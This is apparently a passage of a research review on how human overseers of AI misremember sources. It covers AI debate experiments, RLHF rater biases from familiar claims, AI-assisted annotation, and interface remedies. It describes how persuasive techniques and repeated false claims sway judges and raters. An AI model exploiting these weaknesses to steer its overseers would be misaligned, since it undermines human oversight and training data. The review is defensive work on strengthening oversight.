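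Both teams also examined the debates that judges got wrong. The most common problem was poor use of evidence by the debater with the right answer, in 46% of the wrong verdicts in the earlier study and 67% in the later one. Judges missed a clear argument in 38% of the earlier cases, and misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the later ones.

Neither list of errors includes crediting a claim to the wrong source. But researchers could have spotted that error only if the judge's writing revealed it, and even then they might have counted it as inattention.

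### Debates about things judges already have views on

The hidden stories were fiction, so judges had little knowledge of their own to draw on. More recent experiments use real topics. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to assess claims about the disease. The debaters, both GPT-4o, cited reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological topics. Their debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

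| Study | Right after a debate | Right after a single adviser | Debates per judge on the same story or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | 1 |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | 1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% (63% before) | 60% (61% before) | About 9 |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% (41% before) | 49% (51% before) | 1 |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the questions differed in difficulty. Part of the gain in the last row may be luck, since those judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Another group in the same study improved from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, but that rise was not statistically reliable.

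The single adviser is also a weak baseline for comparing with debate, because the researchers make it argue for the wrong answer half of the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), no public test had shown that people judge better with a method such as debate than when they freely consult a leading AI model.

Judges may also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a technique such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in debates that weren't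 selected this way.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. People may remember the first speaker's claims better, or the two mysteries in which the true side spoke first may just have been easier.

This experiment also came closest to asking judges who had said what. After their verdict, participants answered questions about which side had argued in a biased way, and only 30% identified it correctly. Those who did were less likely than the others to choose that side's suspect (48% against 63%). However, the questions tested whether people had noticed a style of argument, not whether they remembered the source of a claim.

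### When jurors remember discussion as evidence

Jurors, like the judge of a debate, have to separate evidence from what other people say about it. The 275 mock jurors whose data Xie reanalysed took part in the first of two experiments in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024). After an online discussion with two scripted jurors, they had to say from memory whether various statements came from the trial, the discussion, both or neither. On average, they attributed 18.6% of the false details from the discussion to the trial.

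Disagreement between the scripted jurors seemed to reduce these errors for false details that favoured the prosecution. The share credited to the trial was 27% when the jurors agreed and 19% when they contradicted each other. For details that favoured the defence, disagreement made almost no difference (13% against 12%). In a debate, an opponent can contradict false claims, so the judge might make fewer such errors. But jurors who agreed also repeated the detail, which could explain the difference for prosecution details.

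Only a third of the participants had no suspicions about the discussion, and most had already favoured a guilty verdict before it began. In the second experiment, 339 people therefore read about a more ambiguous case and then read a written discussion among four jurors. The discussion contained four false details, all favouring the same side. On average, participants misremembered 1.39 of the four (about 35%) as coming from the trial when the details favoured the defence, and 1.17 (about 29%) when the details favoured the prosecution.

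This time, the false details also affected verdicts. The share of participants who would convict fell from 67% to 49% after the discussion that favoured the defence, and rose from 66% to 75% after the one that favoured the prosecution.

It is unclear whether memory errors caused these changes. Cullen and colleagues found no sign that they did, but could easily have missed such an effect. The analysis tested whether the two groups reached different verdicts because one made more source errors than the other. Both groups made similar numbers of errors, and an error would push one group towards conviction and the other towards acquittal, so the effects could cancel out. Participants may also have known that a detail came from another juror and believed it anyway. A debate judge could likewise be swayed by an assertion she knows is only an assertion.

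An earlier experiment by Thorley and colleagues, which Cullen and colleagues describe, did find that participants who remembered false details as trial evidence were more likely to vote guilty. But people who already thought the defendant was guilty may have been readier to accept those details as evidence.

Half of the participants in the second experiment read a warning from the trial judge that other jurors might distort their memory of the evidence. The warning had no reliable effect on source errors or verdicts, and only 11 of the 170 people who received it mentioned it when they summarised the judge's instructions. An instruction to trust only verified quotations could fail in the same way if a debate judge forgets it or forgets which claims were quotations.

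### Why a short debate needs little source memory

The mock jurors had to answer from memory, whereas the judge of a short debate can look back. The transcripts in the experiment by Khan and colleagues had at most 900 words, and each quotation kept its label. A judge who wonders whether a claim came from the guideline or the debater can check in seconds. She also knows that one of the debaters is arguing for a wrong answer, while the mock jurors had no obvious reason to distrust their colleagues.

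The debater with the right answer gains by pointing out when an opposing claim has no quotation behind it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could also explain their thinking after each round, which let debaters correct misunderstandings. Debaters can make such corrections only while the debate continues, and in a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round.

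Moderately longer debates don't seem to cause much trouble either. In a pilot experiment, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. At the longer length, a three-round debate would run to about 2,000 words. Accuracy after debates stayed between 86% and 92% across their pilot and main experiments with GPT-4 models. In the questionnaire, 56% of judges said longer arguments were easier to judge.

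### Long debates, breaks and related topics

A judge will check a claim's source only if she thinks to. The mock jurors who credited a juror's claim to the trial may not have doubted their memory enough to check the transcript. A judge might reread all of a 2,000-word debate before deciding, but with 50,000 words she would have to rely on her impression of most of it and would look up only the claims she was unsure about.

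Breaks could have a similar effect. Michael and colleagues let participants take their turns whenever they liked, although they set aside times each week to keep debates moving. A judge who returned the next day still had the transcript and the panel of quotations. But if she read only the newest round, she would have to remember which earlier claims the debaters had supported.

The risk is probably greatest when someone judges many debates on related topics, because she won't have the old transcripts in front of her. Every debate between a right and a wrong answer includes a case for the wrong one. Even if she rejects it, she may later mistake some of its claims for background knowledge when she judges a related question. She will also sometimes accept the wrong answer. If she were wrong in 12% of debates, as the judges in Khan and colleagues' study were, 100 debates about medicines would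 leave her with about 12 false conclusions that could influence later verdicts.

The design of most of the experiments prevented this. The judges of hidden-story debates saw only one question about each story, and Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate to avoid contamination from other debates. Rahman and colleagues' judges did assess several claims about COVID-19, so a claim from one debate could have affected the next, but the published accuracy figures combine all the sessions and so don't show whether this happened.

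Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate affects answers to a related question. For example, people read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answered a question about an accident in 2000. Judges who answered a related question were right 58% of the time, about as often as those who answered the question they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. But the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing.

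If a judge's conclusions do carry over from one debate to the next, this is useful when the first verdict was right, but a wrong verdict would make her start the next debate leaning towards the wrong side. Neither debater could easily correct her, because they would not know her opinion came from an earlier debate, and she might not remember this herself.

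## Could source confusion bias the human ratings used to train AI?

Companies use people's ratings of AI answers to train later models, so a rater's mistake about a source could affect answers she never sees. If raters believe a claim because a model keeps making it, they may give higher ratings to answers that repeat it, and the next model may make the claim more often. Nobody has demonstrated this whole loop, but researchers have measured several related faults in human ratings.

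### From a rating to a model's behaviour

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, or rate a single answer. A second AI, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, which are called preference data. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

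A common version gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Developers also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has strength *β*, ideal training would multiply each answer's starting probability by e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and then rescale the probabilities to total 100%. When *β* is small, a slight difference in score can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot.

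Suppose the reviewer in the dose example now rates pairs of answers. The loop would run like this:

1. The model gives a maximum of 80 milligrams in many of its answers.
2. She reads the figure often enough for it to become familiar.
3. Later, she compares an answer that says 80 with one that correctly says 40. She has forgotten where she saw the higher figure and thinks she already knew it, as people did with trivia they had just read.
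4. She chooses the answer that says 80.
5. The reward model learns to score that figure higher, and the next model gives it more often.
6. Raters see it more often still.

The loop could break at several points. If both answers say 80, her choice between them won't depend on the dose. She might look the figure up, or, if her questions vary, she might never see the same claim twice. Ghafouri and colleagues also mention the view that human feedback will matter less as developers rely more on rewards based on what a computer can check, such as whether a calculation is right. They reply that human judgements remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

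Repetition can also make opinions seem truer. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, tested 552 people on statements that included opinions, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". The effect appeared when people had first sorted the statements by topic, but not when they had identified which were opinions. A rater who considers only which answer is more helpful might not notice that a familiar statement is an opinion.

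### Why a shared mistake is worse than a random one

Individual ratings are unreliable, and adding raters is the usual remedy. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.241 for single raters of text, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A standard formula gives the average of *k* raters a reliability of *kρ* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is one rater's reliability. For nine raters, this comes to about 0.74. But reliability only means that another panel would give similar ratings, so two panels that believe the same false claim will agree and both be wrong.

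The first experiment by Lin and colleagues can illustrate the difference. Moderators rated 45.3% of new headlines and 48.5% of repeated ones as true. Suppose that 101 raters independently accept false claims at these rates, depending on whether the claim is new or familiar, and that the majority decides. The majority is wrong if at least 51 raters accept the claim. On average, about 46 would accept a new claim and 49 a familiar one, and chance would typically move the total by about five either way. The majority would therefore be wrong about 17% of the time for a new claim and 38% for a familiar one.

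The table repeats the calculation for other panel sizes, and for a claim that just over half of raters accept.

| Number of raters | Wrong majority if each accepts the claim with probability 45.3% | 48.5% | 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 47% | 54% |
| 101 | 17% | 38% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 17% | 90% |

Adding raters reduces the risk as long as fewer than half tend to accept the claim, but it does not remove their shared bias. Once familiarity pushes acceptance past half, adding raters makes the wrong result more likely. If the effect of experience were instead random, making some raters more inclined to accept the claim and others equally less inclined, average acceptance would stay at 45.3% and the risk for 101 raters would stay at about 17%. If only half of the raters had seen the claim before, the risk would be about 27%, so a team could reduce it by mixing new raters with experienced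 ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger for most false claims. The moderators' percentages combine true and false headlines, and the moderators rated the false ones lower. If raters accepted a false claim 35% of the time when it was new and 38.2% when it was familiar, 101 raters would reach a wrong majority less than 1% of the time either way. Familiarity therefore matters most for claims that already divide raters, such as a plausible claim about the dose of a drug that few of them know. The illustration also assumes that all raters are equally likely to accept the claim.

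A reward model can learn the bias even if most people choose the correct answer. Suppose the same two percentages described how often people chose a false answer over a correct one. The reward model would score the false answer 0.19 points below the correct one if the claim were new, but only 0.06 below if it were familiar. With a *β* of 0.1, a model that gave both answers equally often before training would afterward give the false one 13% of the time if the claim were new and 35% if it were familiar. This assumes that the reward model matches people's choices exactly and that training reaches its ideal result, which real training may not do. Under those assumptions, a difference of three percentage points in ratings would become a difference of 22 points in the model's answers.

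Ghafouri and colleagues found that errors in real ratings can be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the half of annotators who rated similar prompts less consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

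The result does not show which verdicts were right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The inconsistency also may not involve memory for sources. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers think people have no basis for a stable preference about such a greeting.

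### Raters prefer text that sounds familiar

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters favour typical text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a preference dataset. Each pair responded to the same prompt, and annotators had rated both answers equally correct. To measure how typical each answer was, they calculated the probability of its words using a language model that had not yet gone through preference training.

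They then modelled the reward as

*r* = *r*<sub>true</sub> + *α* log *π*<sub>ref</sub>,

plus noise. Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under the untrained model, and *α* is the weight that raters give to typicality. If raters did not care about typicality, *α* would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so raters reliably called the more typical answer more helpful.

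Training can amplify this preference. When several answers are equally useful, ideal training would raise each one's starting probability to the power 1 + *α*/*β*. If *α* and *β* are equal, the power is 2, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that this helps explain why trained models give such similar answers, like the same joke about coffee each time. Less varied answers would also strengthen the loop, because raters would see the same claims more often.

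Their result concerns familiar-sounding language, though, not claims that a particular rater has seen before. A rater may prefer an easy-to-read sentence without thinking she learned its content anywhere. The correctness ratings also came from annotators, so if an annotator had mistaken a familiar falsehood for a fact, the analysis would have counted that answer as correct.

Tone and layout can influence ratings too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that people are more likely to believe confident statements, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that human evaluators favour answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. A rater could have all these preferences and still remember that an AI wrote the answers.

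Replacing people with AI raters may not solve the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI judges seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer any text they can easily predict. They cannot misremember a guideline as a human would, but they could still reward claims for being common in their training data.

### Raters who see an AI's answer first

Many teams now use AI-assisted annotation, in which an AI suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Raters no longer have to label data from scratch, but they all see the same suggestion.

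Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much this changes the labels. They hired 410 people to label quotes from community conversations, including 200 quotes from New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some labellers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options.

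The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people saw no suggestions and by 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. By the same measure, all five people agreed on 8% of the labels in the unassisted group and 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions. A project manager who treated agreement as a sign of quality would have judged the assisted labels far more reliable.

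The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. One theme, making decisions based on data, appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. The task partly required interpretation, so some of the assisted labels may have been improvements, but people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions could no longer test them independently.

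In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with definite answers, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw what each figure was "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct, although the researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some. People caught 82% of errors such as altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

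If five people each had a 69% chance of missing such an error, a majority would accept it about 82% of the time, and a majority of 101 people would almost always accept it. This again assumes that people decide independently and are equally likely to miss it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when people corrected suggested labels than when they worked alone. In their own experiment, people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

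Neither experiment shows source confusion, because the suggestions were on the screen when people made their decisions. However, the assisted annotators in the New York task said they understood it better, even though they did no better on test questions. If some later treated the AI's labels as their own understanding, source confusion could add to the original error, but nobody tested this.

### Raters who hand the work to an AI

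Some raters may let an AI do their rating without telling anyone. The dataset then records the AI's judgement as a person's, even if nobody has misremembered anything.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do that work. The firings confirm that this happens in the industry but not how often.

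Estimates of AI use in other online work vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied the questions or pasted in text from elsewhere. Based on these records and participants' own reports, they suspected AI use by 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI, and about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots completing surveys except on Mechanical Turk, where the figure was 16%. That measure is narrower, because people can complete a survey themselves and still paste in a few AI-written paragraphs.

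AI use also makes answers more alike. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 chose a scientist or technologist. Raters who consult the same AI may share its errors, so a team should not treat their ratings as independent.

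Researchers do not always remove AI-generated answers from their data. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and six of those 44 researchers said they had kept some without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

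### How a data team could check

To look for the loop, a team could give new and experienced raters the same claims. It would need to establish independently which claims were false, and use its records to find which ones the experienced raters had often seen in AI answers. If familiarity is the problem, experienced raters should accept more of the false claims they had often seen than new raters do, but not more of the ones they had rarely seen.

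The comparison with rare claims matters because experience also changes raters in other ways. They may learn about the subject, grow tired or become more lenient, and those who stay in the job may differ from those who leave. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for one such problem, in which ratings partly reflect the rater's state after sustained stressful work. To reduce these differences, a team could randomly choose which raters see a harmless false claim during normal work, test everyone later, and then tell them the truth.

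To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45.3% to 48.5%, such a test would need about 3,800 independent ratings from each group. Checking whether the rise was larger for common claims than for rare ones would take about twice as many ratings in each of the four combinations of rater group and claim type. Ratings by the same person or of the same claim are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher, and a small pilot that found no difference would be only weak evidence against an effect.

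A clear difference would show only that exposure changed ratings. To test for source confusion, the team would have to ask raters where they had learned each claim and compare their answers with the records of what they had read. If raters who had seen a claim in their queue named textbooks as its source more often than raters randomly assigned not to see it, some of those who had seen it would probably be misremembering, though no single answer would prove a mistake.

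Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing some items again, rewording others and changing the order of answers to find unstable ratings. These checks would help a team measure random error, but a rater who has adopted a false claim may repeat it consistently and pass them. Repeating items could also make a false claim more familiar. The team would therefore need some items with independently verified answers, and could test whether ratings of those items change as raters gain experience.

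Copied AI judgements need a different test, because a choice between two answers has no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, suggest having an AI answer the same questions and grouping the questions by its answer. Within each group, the team scores a worker by how much more often she agrees with another worker when they judge the same question than when they judge different ones. Workers who used their own judgement should agree more often on the same question. Someone who always copied the AI would give the same answer throughout the group, so she would agree with others no more often on the same question, and her score would be close to zero.

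Their method performed well in simulations based on two sets of human labels, but it may miss a rater who forms her own opinion and then adjusts it to match the AI's. A low score also would not show whether a rater copied the AI's answer, absorbed its claims over months of work, or reached the same conclusions independently.

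## Which interface designs and work routines reduce source confusion?

An employer could help the reviewer in the dose example at three points: when she first reads the AI's figure, during the three weeks before she sees it again, and when she decides whether to approve the second answer. At the first two points, the aim is to improve what she remembers or believes. At the third, a tool can look up the source for her, so her memory matters less.

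Most experiments on these measures tested belief, a few tested decisions, and almost none tested memory for sources. Memory for a source does not always predict whether someone believes or acts on a claim. A reviewer might remember that an AI supplied a dose and still find it convincing, or forget where she read it and reject it because she knows the right figure.

### Labels and warnings at first reading

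A label gives the reader a source to remember with the claim. It fails if she doesn't notice it, as many of König and colleagues' readers probably didn't, or if she later forgets it.

General warnings that some statements may be false seem to do little. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, a warning made no reliable difference, whether people received it before first reading the statements or just before judging them. For warnings given just before judgement, the effect of repetition was 0.38 standard deviations with a warning and 0.37 without. However, many papers did not report whether participants were warned, so these comparisons cover only 204 of the 366 effect sizes for the first reading and 107 for the later judgement. Ye and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a warning helped, but only if it came with the instructions for the first reading.

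Signals attached to particular statements worked better. Without any signal, repetition raised belief by 0.43 standard deviations. When participants had a signal at first reading that a statement was false, they later rated it 0.18 standard deviations less true than new statements. Ye and colleagues estimated the difference between these two conditions at 0.66 standard deviations, after adjusting for other differences between the studies.

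They also give a figure for each type of signal, but these figures are easy to misread. For example, the figure for labels is 0.04. If this is the effect of repetition on labelled statements, labels worked almost perfectly, because repetition barely made those statements seem truer. If it is the difference between labelled and unlabelled statements, labels had almost no effect.

The figures are probably differences. Their average, weighted by the number of effect sizes, is −0.68, which is close to the adjusted difference of −0.66 and far from the effect of −0.18. Ye and colleagues also conclude that labels did less than the other signals, which would make little sense if labels had removed the effect. The last column of the table adds each figure to 0.43 to estimate how repetition affected belief. These estimates are rough because the 0.43 is not adjusted for other differences between studies.

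| Sign that a statement was false | Effect sizes | Published figure | Estimated effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "disputed" | 5 | +0.04 | +0.47 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | 7 | −0.57 | −0.14 |
| Unreliable source | 16 | −0.73 | −0.30 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | 2 | −0.91 | −0.48 |
| Feedback later, such as at the end of the reading session | 7 | −1.12 | −0.69 |

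On this reading, people rated repeated statements from unreliable sources about 0.30 rather than 0.73 standard deviations less true than new ones. Participants would then have recollected about 40% of the sources, rather than nearly two thirds, under the simple model of recollection and familiarity applied to Begg, Anas and Farinacci's experiments.

All of these estimates rest on few results, and vague and clear labels may differ in effect even though the estimate for labels averages them together. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling readers that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact, while labeling it "false" eliminated the effect of repetition.

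A label that is just "AI-generated" is even vaguer, since it names a source that may usually be right. It can also make people doubt true claims. Spearing and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-written, whether or not the headlines were true. A label giving the claim's status, such as "AI, not checked" or "AI, contradicted by the guideline", might serve a reviewer better. None of these experiments tested how such a label affects source memory.

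### Making sources look different

The source-monitoring framework predicts that people will confuse two sources less if their memories of each source differ more. *The AI Memory Gap* therefore suggests using different colours, animations or ways of interacting for an AI's text and a person's own. In a review tool, AI answers could have a coloured background, and guideline extracts could keep the publisher's layout.

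Colour-coding claims by source is an untested proposal. Pillai and Fazio's experiments give some reason for caution, because participants remembered poorly who had shared a headline despite seeing a photograph. It may be easier to remember whether a claim came from an AI or a guideline than which of many strangers shared it, but readers could still forget the colour along with the source.

The colour also disappears when someone copies the claim. If a colleague mentions the dose in an email, it looks the same to the reviewer as everything else that colleague writes. A tool could keep the colour when people copy text within the tool, but not when they retype or paraphrase the text.

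### Turning claims into questions

Presenting an AI's claim as a question might stop it from becoming more believable. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, tested question phrasing with little-known trivia. Some people read statements such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", and others read the same content as questions. They then rated the truth of items they had read and new ones from 1 to 6.

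The table shows the effect of repetition divided by how much that effect varied between people. This makes the rows comparable with each other but not with the meta-analysis. The last row is recalculated from the test statistics, because the published values of 0.31 and 0.16 were calculated with a different formula.

| Experiment | Items read as statements | Items read as questions |
|---|---|---|
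| 100 people, each reading one form | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 325 people, each reading one form | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| 235 people, each reading both forms | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Questions weakened the effect of repetition in all three experiments but did not eliminate it. The effect of 0.24 in the first experiment was not statistically reliable, but that group had only 48 people, and the effects in the two larger experiments were reliable.

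In the second experiment, some participants first read questions and later rated statements. Repetition affected them about as little as it affected people who saw questions both times. Their situation is closer to a reviewer's, because a tool might turn the first answer into a question, but a later answer or a colleague would probably state the dose as a fact.

Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question makes people less certain by prompting them to think of alternatives, such as lithium deposits in Australia. In the third experiment, repetition increased certainty less for questions than for statements, but this does not prove that lower certainty caused the lower belief.

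The result most relevant to source confusion is in a footnote. In the third experiment, participants also said whether they had known the information before. Phrasing items as questions did not reliably change how repetition affected these answers. Questions may therefore make a claim less convincing without stopping people from thinking they already knew it. The experiment did not test whether participants remembered where they had read the information.

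A review tool could present an AI's claim as a question, such as "Can adults take up to 80 milligrams a day?", beside a box for the reviewer's verdict. This would also prompt her to judge accuracy at first reading, which itself offers some protection. But to assess the AI's wording or reasoning, she would still have to read its original answer, which would state the claim. Someone would also have to write the questions, and an AI that wrote them could leave out a condition, such as a lower limit for people with kidney disease.

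### Correcting the claim or discrediting the AI

A colleague can correct a false claim after the reviewer has read it. People often still rely on misinformation to some extent after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. But a correction has one advantage over a label, because if the reviewer learns that the maximum is 40 milligrams and why, she can later reject the figure of 80 without remembering who gave it.

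Spearing and colleagues compared corrections with attempts to lower trust in AI. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a one-sided, AI-written article supporting trickle-down economics. Before reading the AI-written article, some participants read a passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and make false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

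About a minute after finishing, participants rated their agreement with statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information. The passage lowered people's trust in AI, but they relied on the article as much as before. The disclaimer had no reliable effect on either outcome.

The second experiment, with 620 people, added a 77-word correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and outlined criticisms of trickle-down economics. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more people agreed with the article's position than a control group did. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming equal groups of about 103 people.

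| What accompanied the AI's article | Agreement above the control group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| A passage discrediting AI beforehand | 0.60 |
| A correction afterwards | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The correction reliably reduced the article's influence, while the effect of the passage about AI narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that correcting works better than discrediting. Using both worked better than using either alone. The remaining influence of 0.20 was not reliably different from zero, though a small influence could have persisted.

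Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted AI may not have known enough economics to spot the flaws in the arguments. If so, a training session on AI errors might make the reviewer more suspicious in general without helping her reject a particular incorrect dose, because she would still need to know that the dose is wrong or look it up.

The experiment did not test source memory or what people believed weeks later. It also used a persuasive article on a disputed policy, but a correction to a dose can be more precise, giving the right figure and the page it comes from.

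### When to correct

Warning people before they read something false seems about as effective overall as correcting it afterwards, though researchers disagree about which to do. According to Spearing and colleagues, some studies favour advance warnings, because people can prepare counterarguments. Others slightly favour later corrections, because people then have both the claim and the correction in mind.

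Discrediting a source may also work better after the claim than before it. In *Don't believe them!* (2024), Ecker, Prike and colleagues had people read misinformation about fictional events, then immediately discredited its sources. Spearing and colleagues report that mentioning a source's conflict of interest or poor track record reduced people's reliance on the misinformation. But the timing may not explain the difference. The events were everyday situations, such as a restaurant closing, so readers could probably think of other explanations for them more easily than they could find faults in an argument about tax.

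In the meta-analysis, the estimated effect was larger for later feedback (−1.12) than for immediate feedback (−0.91). These estimates are based on only seven and two effect sizes, too few to justify delaying a correction. A reviewer might also use the false claim before it is corrected.

One correction may not be enough, because it comes after the claim, and the sleeper effect is more likely in that order. A team could show the correction again when the same subject next comes up. The correction can probably repeat the false claim, since Ye and colleagues note that current evidence gives less reason than before to fear that this increases belief in it.

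To correct a claim, the team also has to know who read it. If a developer finds that a model has been stating twice the correct maximum dose for a drug, a record of which reviewers saw those answers would let the team write to them and reopen their approvals. Without that record, the team could only warn everyone that the model sometimes makes mistakes, and such general warnings seem to have little effect.

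### Writing down the source while it is known

The University of Bayreuth press release *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), on the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, recommends documenting from the outset how people create content. It says that students, for example, cannot realistically be expected to remember how they used AI in their coursework.

*The AI Memory Gap* suggests annotating drafts and saving intermediate versions. It advises recording where ideas came from as well as which sentences an AI wrote. An auditor who rewrites an AI's finding is likely to forget where it came from and whether she tested it, so she could add the note "AI suggested this, I have not tested it." Labeling the faults she found herself could also stop her from later crediting them to the AI.

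Zindulka and colleagues did not test how much such records help. A note would be useful only if the auditor made it at the time and looked at it later.

Overseers may also confuse sources less if they look things up themselves. *The AI Memory Gap* hypothesizes that people may remember a search less well when an AI does it, because they miss the steps that normally leave distinctive memories, such as moving through papers or websites. If this is right, a reviewer who opens a guideline and finds the dosing table would remember the source better than one who reads an extract in a chat window.

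### Logs that show what an AI wrote

A provenance record stores which source supplied each claim or passage. It can make source memory unnecessary if it is accurate and the overseer consults it.

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a writing tool that keeps such a record. The tool highlights AI-written text in orange and AI-influenced text in green. It also displays the AI's share of the document and a timeline of the writer's prompts. Clicking a highlighted passage shows the prompt behind it.

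Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes writing a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes writing another in a plain editor with access to the same AI. On average, the AI wrote 3.5% of the final text in HaLLMark and 13.7% in the plain editor. Writers also rated HaLLMark much more helpful for telling others how they had used AI, at 6.3 out of 7 compared with 3.1. Hoque and colleagues did not test whether the writers later remembered what the AI had contributed, or whether the tool improved any decision.

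The lower share of AI text does not necessarily mean that writers used fewer of the AI's ideas, since they asked the AI for help about as often in both editors. HaLLMark also removes the orange highlight from any text the writer rewrites, and one participant said the highlighting encouraged them to modify the AI's text. Writers could mark a rewritten passage as influenced by the AI, but only by hand.

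HaLLMark stops marking text as the AI's once users reword it. This would be a serious weakness in a tool for overseers, because Zindulka and colleagues' participants most often claimed the AI's ideas as their own when they had written them up in their own words. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect AI-influenced text automatically, but the methods were not reliable enough. An auditing tool could instead keep the AI's original finding and link every later version to it, so that rewording would not erase its origin.

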